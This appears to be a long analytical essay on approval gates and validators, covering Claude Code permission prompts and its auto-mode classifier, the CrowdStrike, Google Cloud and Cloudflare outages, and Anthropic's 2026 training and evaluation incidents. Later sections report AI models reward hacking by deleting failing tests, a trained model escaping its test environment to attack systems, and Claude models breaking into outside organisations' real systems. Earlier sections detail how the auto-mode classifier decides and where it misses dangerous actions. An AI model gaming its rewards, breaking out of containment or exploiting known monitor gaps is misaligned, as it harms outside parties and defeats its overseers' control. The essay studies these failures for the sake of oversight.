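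Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some requests. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a single command, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore a poor measure of inattention.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

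Not all of these blanket permissions are reckless. The 62% includes any user who once told Claude Code to stop asking about the test command. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where a bad command can't reach anything valuable, and some of the 25% of sessions may have run there. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent slightly more often than new users, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

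### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts by showing a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid professional testers. It hired them through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

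The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a newer mode in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that it allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

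| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the human both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, so adding the human stops about one more dangerous command in every 176 and requires someone to answer every prompt.

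The human adds so little partly because the human and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. A more attentive person would still be worth having, since catching half of the classifier's misses would bring the combined catch rate to 94.5%.

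Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The compliance budget would predict this decline. But unless the experimenters randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, the decline may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click quickly get there sooner.

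A seeded fault measures the share of faults a gate stops, d(1 − b) in the earlier notation, but doesn't show why the gate missed the others. A tester who approved a dangerous command may have misjudged it or never read it. These commands were clearly dangerous, so not reading seems more likely. If testers who read a command recognised the danger 80% of the time, about 83% of all testers approved or refused without really reading. A gate that stops only 13.6% of faults can easily do net harm. In the release example, it would do so if having the gate lowered the testers' catch rate from 70% to 65%.

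There are several reasons to be cautious about the result. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if the agent can work for hours without stopping, and it published the study in a product announcement. It gave no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have guessed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could be harmed. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Real users may do better than 13.6%, but to match the classifier they would have to block about six and a half times as many of these commands as the testers did.

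### Why people miss rare dangers

Someone who reads a command can still miss a danger that almost never occurs. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that an image contained none.

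Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it grows as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals are susceptible too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

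Researchers still dispute the causes. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, or may need stronger evidence before they report a find. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty answers that people corrected when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame wandering attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people. The last two explanations are discouraging for permission prompts. An agent runs a command as soon as the user approves it, so the user can't correct a hasty approval if the damage is permanent, and the prompts interrupt users whose minds are on another task.

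The effect is also hard to fix. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that have failed, including a forced delay before people can answer and an eye tracker that shows searchers which parts of the image they haven't looked at. Results for adding a second searcher are mixed. This suggests that the obvious improvements to a permission prompt, such as making the user wait three seconds before the "approve" button works, may not help much.

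Rarity probably explains only part of the testers' failure in Anthropic's study. Wolfe's participants knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, and they still found 70% of the rare targets. The testers were working on a coding task, and nobody had told them to expect a dangerous command. Searching an image also differs from reading a line of text, so the effect of rarity may not be the same size.

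### False weapons in real luggage

Airports face the same difficulty, since almost no passengers carry bombs, and they routinely use seeded faults. A threat image projection system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system shows that it was fake. Screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would and get immediate feedback on their performance.

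The system also measures screeners' performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require the system and that screeners at the European airport they studied caught 88% of the projected threats. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

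Screeners who catch 88% of projected threats may not catch 88% of real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The tests behind these figures probably differed in many ways, but a gap that wide shows how much a catch rate depends on the faults testers choose.

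Seeded faults can also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in one display out of ten. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students after each extra display where the T was. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in this version, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students mainly got better at finding the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that this was because they looked towards items that resembled the frequent target, as they didn't examine more items in total.

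A coding agent could copy the airports by occasionally showing a fake dangerous command that never runs, then telling the user it was fake. This would be an easy way to measure how often users catch dangerous commands. A company with 1,000 developers could show each of them one fake command a month, which would repeat Anthropic's study every month with its own staff on their own projects. A team that showed only 50 fake commands would learn much less, because if the true catch rate were 13.6%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 4% and 23%.

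Seeding prompts looks less practical as a way to keep people alert. Becker's extra displays raised the share that contained a target from 10% to 25%. At that rate, one prompt in six would be a false alarm, which few developers would put up with, while one a month would hardly change what they expect to see. Training on seeded deletions also might not help them notice a leaked password.

### How auto mode decides

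Anthropic's answer was to stop asking people about most actions. In auto mode, actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, go ahead as before. Others go to the classifier, which works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to whether it should block the action. Its instructions tell it to block in case of doubt.
2. If the filter says yes, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

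The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It checks each action against more than 20 rules, including rules against destroying data, weakening security and skipping a review on shared systems. Then it checks whether the user authorised the action. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

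The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. This tradeoff is reasonable if the alternative is bypass mode, because users would probably turn off a classifier that blocked one in 12 harmless actions.

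A block doesn't interrupt the user either. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent would need an average of 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks by mistake, so a user who gets these prompts has good reason to read them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those. About one blocked action in six is then dangerous, so blocked actions deserve the user's attention much more than actions in general.

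Auto mode also closes some of the gaps that users' permission rules had left in the old gate. It ignores the broadest rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve one category of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

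The new gate spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for teams and recommended using it in isolated environments. From 14 August 2026, it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. By then, Anthropic's documentation listed isolation as an extra layer of defence that auto mode didn't require. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those three plans. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

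People can still choose manual mode, and organisations can turn auto mode off. But prompts for shell commands in manual mode now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who is tired of the prompts can approve a command and leave manual mode with one click.

### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

How often the classifier fails depends heavily on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the first independent evaluation in April. They wrote 128 tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk open, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones (uncertainty range 74% to 87%). Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

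| What the classifier faced | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic, March |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic with Apollo Research, August |
| 1,053 seeded commands | 11% | Anthropic, August |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | Anthropic, March |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues, April |

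The figures differ mainly because it is harder to tell which actions users would have approved when they say less clearly what an agent may do. Ji and colleagues describe their result as coming from a different workload, not as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version, which Anthropic has since changed.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

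Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grader may share blind spots with the classifier, as both are AI models. Users also chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest systems, as Anthropic advised, the comparison is biased against manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, such harm would have been more common per session in auto mode overall.

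Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never received, so it had learned more than the specific examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks and left few for auto mode to stop.

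Together, these results make a good case for using auto mode instead of prompts that people approve by reflex, and a stronger case for using it instead of bypass mode. They don't justify relying on auto mode when instructions are vague. A user who leaves an agent alone with a loosely worded task because the classifier blocked 89% of seeded commands trusts the classifier too much, and would do better to state exactly what the agent may change.

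Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This review depends on careful reading, but even early in a session the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. A company that follows the recommendation should keep prompts few enough for staff to read and plant test commands to check that they do.

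## A validator that was trusted and wrong: CrowdStrike in July 2024

An automatic validator checks every item, whereas a person may approve a dangerous command without reading it. The validator's value therefore depends only on its detection rate. On 19 July 2024, a validator at the security company CrowdStrike passed a faulty update that crashed millions of computers.

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which monitors their computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can see and block what other programs do. An ordinary program that fails usually just closes, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

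Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a hearing record published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, American lawmakers described grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems. One of them cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

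### Two ways to release an update

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release paths. One path was for changes to the sensor's own software. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on each new version, then released it in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. It moved to the next stage only if nothing broke. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

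The other path was for "Rapid Response Content", which is data, not code. It sets which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without releasing a new sensor. An automated Content Validator checked each update before release. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*, CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers at once. Staying a version behind did not protect customers from a bad update, because that choice applied only to the sensor software.

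### How field 21 crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives enough detail to follow the failure step by step:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11 with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers write a detection rule by stating what each field of the template must contain.
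2. A definitions file listed 21 fields for this template, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
3. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. A stress test in March had the same gap.
4. In March and April, CrowdStrike released four rules based on the template. They also had wildcards in field 21, and they worked.
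5. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in field 21. The validator compared it with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields, and passed it.
6. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity of this kind, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached the 8.5 million devices. Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed, many of which crashed again whenever they restarted. At first, staff had to repair them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be back online.

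This account comes from CrowdStrike, which caused the outage. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, praised CrowdStrike's response but doubted that its analysis was fully transparent, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The analysis does include data from a crashed computer, which shows 20 valid entries followed by one that points to invalid memory.

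### A check that shares the author's mistake

The definitions file also determined what engineers saw when they wrote a rule. An engineer who filled in field 21 was using the tool correctly, and the validator found nothing wrong because it relied on the same file. The validator therefore could not catch this kind of fault, however well it caught others. A nurse who hears the expected dose before checking it has a similar problem.

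Shared assumptions limit how much extra checks can help. If two checks each catch 90% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. But if both checks miss 5% of faults because of an assumption they share, and each still independently catches 90% of the rest, about 6% get past both. Adding more checks built on the same assumption can't reduce this below 5%.

A second validator that read the definitions file would also have passed the July rule. CrowdStrike needed to compare the rule with the sensor that would run it. The crash came as soon as Windows sent the right kind of notification, so loading the update onto one test computer in normal use would very probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

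The tests were no more independent than the validator. The sensor was missing one input, the kind of defect that mutation testing introduces on purpose, and it still passed all 12 tests.

### Why a clean record proved so little

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the July rules: the testing in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and earlier successful deployments. None of the three involved a sensor reading field 21.

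This is also a clear example of unearned trust. CrowdStrike relied on the validator to decide that the rules were ready, and did not test them in a real sensor or release them in stages. We can't know whether it would have done either without a validator. But a company seems unlikely to send unchecked data to millions of kernels at once, so the validator may well have replaced better precautions.

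In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024), a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company's processes had protected customers for a decade without such an incident. That record is weak evidence that the validator worked, because only bad updates test it. Suppose CrowdStrike released 11 content updates a day for ten years, or about 40,000, and that one in 20,000 could crash computers. Even with no validator, it would have had a 14% chance of getting through the decade without a crash.

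Seeded faults are a better test. If a gate catches all of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its miss rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule for drug trials. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence, provided n is above about 30.

The rule comes from the probability that a gate with miss rate m catches all n seeded faults, which is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest plausible m is the value that makes this probability 5%. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

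| Seeded faults, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so a validator that caught all 300 faults could still have a miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

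The same reasoning applies to CrowdStrike's releases. Four rules without a crash are consistent with a crash rate as high as 53% per rule (calculated exactly, because 3/n is too rough when n is 4). Ten years without an outage are consistent with an average of up to three outages per decade.

These limits assume that the items tested are a fair sample of those that will come later. The four earlier rules were not a fair sample, because they all had a wildcard in the field that mattered. Seeded faults can be unrepresentative too. CrowdStrike could have written 3,000 rules that contradicted the definitions file, and the validator could have caught every one, without CrowdStrike learning anything about errors in the file itself.

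### What each remedy fixes

CrowdStrike's analysis pairs each weakness with a remedy:

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| A check when CrowdStrike builds the sensor (compile time) that the definition and the code have the same number of fields | Nobody had compared the two |
| A check in the running sensor (run time) that a value exists before the sensor reads it | One bad rule could crash Windows |
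| Tests with a specific value in every field | Wildcards hid the missing value |
| A validator check that a rule uses no more fields than the sensor supplies | The validator relied on the definitions file |
| A test of every new rule in the Content Interpreter, the part of the sensor that reads rules | CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with a single test rule |
| Staged rollout of content | A bad rule reached everyone at once |
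| Customer control over content updates | Customers could not wait to see whether an update was safe |

The compile-time check would have stopped this failure in February, before any customer had the template. CrowdStrike put the check into use on 27 July and found no other template with a mismatch. But this check only catches miscounted fields. The run-time check guards against more kinds of mistakes because it prevents the sensor from reading past the end of the list, so a customer might lose one detection rule instead of a whole computer.

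Testing in the real interpreter and staged rollout are even more general, because nobody has to predict the fault. Staging also reveals faults that appear only on customers' computers. If the first stage had included 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged rollout has limits too. By the rule of three, a first stage of 3,000 computers without a crash is still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.1%, which would be 8,500 computers out of 8.5 million. And a detection rule that misses an attack doesn't crash computers, so it could pass every stage.

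According to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024), customers can now choose to be among the first to receive content updates or to take them later. This lets a hospital be more cautious than a software company. Customers who wait get some protection from bad updates but remain exposed to new attacks for longer. Their protection also depends on other customers going first. If every customer waited, CrowdStrike would have to find most faults on its own computers.

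### Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

Two other large companies later had outages with a similar pattern. The first began in Service Control, the Google system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new quota check on 29 May 2025 and released the code region by region. The faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the code reached every region without that part ever running.

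On 12 June, Google added a policy with blank fields, and its systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

The second outage was at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare used a file of traffic characteristics, or features, to recognise automated visitors (Cloudflare, 2025). Its systems generated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The software that read the file allowed at most 200 features, well above the usual 60 or so. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed,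 and traffic took about three hours to mostly recover.

Unlike CrowdStrike's validator, Cloudflare's limit detected the bad file, but the software had no safe way to continue afterwards. Cloudflare has since said that it should treat files from its own systems as cautiously as input from users.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this didn't help because the resulting files went to the whole network at once. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

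| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| How code reached users | Tests, then staged rollout | Region by region | Employees first, then growing shares of customers |
| How configuration reached users | All customers at once | Worldwide within seconds | Whole network within seconds |
| Hidden fault in the code | Read a value that didn't exist | Could not handle blank fields | Crashed if the file was too large |
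| What exposed it | A rule that used field 21 | A policy with blank fields | A file with duplicates |

In all three cases, configuration did not go through the staged rollout that ordinary code had to pass. But the code also had a fault that its own staged rollout had not revealed. A staged rollout only tests code with the data that exists at the time, so new data needs its own rollout. Google's code also lacked a feature flag, a usual precaution that lets engineers switch on a new feature gradually. Google said a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

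We can't tell from these cases whether a configuration change is riskier than a code change. Companies make far more configuration changes, and we hear about the few that cause an outage.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to spread data gradually, put new features behind flags and let requests through if a check stops working. Letting requests through is reasonable for a quota check, where the worst result is some excess use, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a customer's files.

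Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised to release configuration the same way the company releases software. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had finished the work. It built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration in stages, monitors the network and reverses a change if something breaks. If a new file is unreadable, the software should keep using the last good one. If there isn't one, the software either lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever Cloudflare has judged safer for that product.

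### How fast security updates need to be

The argument for a fast path is that attackers also move fast. Meyers told Congress that attackers keep shortening the time between breaking into a network and stealing data from it. If a new rule takes an hour to roll out in stages, some customers go without its protection for that hour.

Nobody has published what such a delay costs, but we can calculate the cost above which staging would not be worthwhile. Suppose an outage like CrowdStrike's happens once in 40,000 updates and causes $5.4 billion in losses, an average of $135,000 per update. If staging prevents nearly all of that damage, it is worthwhile as long as the delay costs all customers combined less than about $135,000 per update. An hour's delay could cost much more than that for an update that blocks a widespread attack in progress, but it probably costs much less for most of the 10 to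 12 updates a day. The July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so it could probably have waited an hour.

IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike still releases 10 to 12 content updates a day with the new checks in place. Staging delays each update but doesn't have to reduce the number of updates. Staging wasn't a new idea either. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that the security company Symantec had begun releasing updates incrementally after one of its updates crashed Windows computers in 2007.

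Cloudflare's next outage shows how changes that aren't urgent can end up on a fast path. On 5 December 2025, the company was protecting customers against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. TechInformed (2025) reports that the flaw had the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Cloudflare (2025) says it was rolling out part of this protection gradually when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They switched off the tool, which nobody needed at the time, through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old bug and caused errors for about 25 minutes on sites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic. After the November outage, the company had planned to replace that system's instant updates, but it hadn't finished.

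Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". Even when they are necessary, a very short first stage might be enough to catch the worst faults. In both Cloudflare outages, automated monitoring detected the problem within about three minutes. A smaller first stage might take longer to reveal a fault because its signal would be weaker, but for CrowdStrike's July update, running it on a few thousand computers for ten minutes first would probably have been enough to stop the release.

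## Checks on training and testing at Anthropic in 2026

CrowdStrike's validator took little time to run, and the company trusted it too much. Anthropic had trouble with two gates in 2026. Its review of the tasks on which it trains its models demanded too much of people's time, and people put too much trust in the isolation of its cybersecurity tests from the internet. Nearly everything known about either gate comes from Anthropic's own disclosures of the failures, and the company chose what to include.

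### How a training task can teach cheating

Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A reinforcement-learning environment is one such task, together with the files and tools the model can use and the scoring program. In a simple environment, the model must fix faulty code and earns a point if the code passes its tests.

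If the model can also edit the tests, it can earn the point by deleting the test that fails. If an honest repair succeeds in 30% of attempts and deleting the test succeeds in 95%, training will favour deletion. Earning a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking. An impossible task may do more damage. If only a wrong answer passes the tests, honest attempts never earn a point, so training can reward only cheating.

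What a model learns in one training environment can spread to others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, when a model called Mythos Preview was in training. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code because some environments mentioned a reviewer, and it did so even on tasks that didn't. It also added many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Before continuing, Anthropic changed the environments and threw away three days of training, a loss it would have avoided by finding the flaws before training began.

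### More environments than people could check

By spring 2026, Anthropic was reviewing all its environments automatically, before and during training. When the monitors flagged one, a person had to decide whether the flag was right. Anthropic says it was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than this system could vet them.

Reviewers' time is the limit, as in code review. Suppose developers submit 200 environments a week, the monitors flag 15% of them, and a person needs 4 hours to settle each flag. Those 30 flags take 120 hours, a full week's work for three people. If the developers double their output, the same three people must either let 30 flags a week pile up or spend only 2 hours on each.

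Reviewers in a hurry also have a reason to dismiss flags, because upholding one means somebody has to find the fault and repair the environment. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It didn't say how many correct flags were dismissed, or whether the reviewers had misjudged these environments or barely looked at them.

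Such dismissals can waste much of what a good monitor finds. If the monitors catch 80% of flawed environments and reviewers dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, the process stops only 60%. Halving the wrong dismissals would raise this to 70%. If Anthropic instead improved the monitors' detection rate to 90%, the process would stop 67.5%.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter criteria alone would make every false alarm slower to clear, and the queue would grow again.

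### A month without changes

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of the backlog and partly because some training runs had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

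During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software and the review process, while the owners of the training environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

These environments were already in the mix, so the old process had failed to keep them out. We can't tell how good that process was without knowing how many flawed environments it had stopped. If 20% of submissions were flawed and 10% of the mix was, it had stopped just over half of the flawed ones. If 50% of submissions were flawed and the mix was the same, it had stopped nearly nine in ten.

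A freeze helps clear a backlog by stopping the queue from growing, but it delays sound changes as well as flawed ones. While it lasts, owners gain nothing by rushing a review, because no environment can enter training. The backlog will return if new environments again arrive faster than reviewers can check them.

Anthropic suspects that its heavy investment in quality control may have prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in that quality control may have contributed to the incidents it later found. To see what would happen without it, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

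The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much the quality control achieved, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas the production mix was mostly sound even before the freeze.

### Tests with an open door

Anthropic also tests how well its new models can attack computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The models run without their usual cyber safeguards so that Anthropic can measure what they can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

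Some of the exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, ran on test machines with live internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither knew the machines were connected. Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations in four incidents.

Anthropic says it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something rare. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Even if the reviews flagged every harmful run they covered, reviewing a 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of finding any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39% of the transcripts.

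Checking the configuration would have been much easier. A program on the test machine can try to open an outside website in seconds, so effort can't explain why nobody did this. More likely, people were sure that the tests were isolated and saw nothing to check, so their believed p in the skipping rule was close to zero.

In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had hardened its own systems, but it says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

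Unearned trust seems to have caused harm here. If Anthropic had known the tests were open to the internet, it would presumably have watched them live or kept some safeguards on. But people don't always take enough care even when they know about the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in one of its tests, and that model also took unauthorised actions online.

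The instructions to the models contained the same mistake as the configuration. They stated that there was no internet access, so they could not act as a second layer of protection, just as CrowdStrike's validator could not catch an error in the file it relied on. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now asks its partners to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the isolation fails.

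### A quick search and a thorough one

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. It had found three by the next day. It told Irregular and started contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

To work this fast, Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the selection had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

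The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, 3,400 times as many as the first. It worked in two stages, like the classifier in auto mode. A scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Starting with a quick search was reasonable, because waiting for a thorough one would have delayed telling the first three organisations. The risk was that people would take the quick result as complete, and the organisation in the fourth incident waited weeks longer to hear about it.

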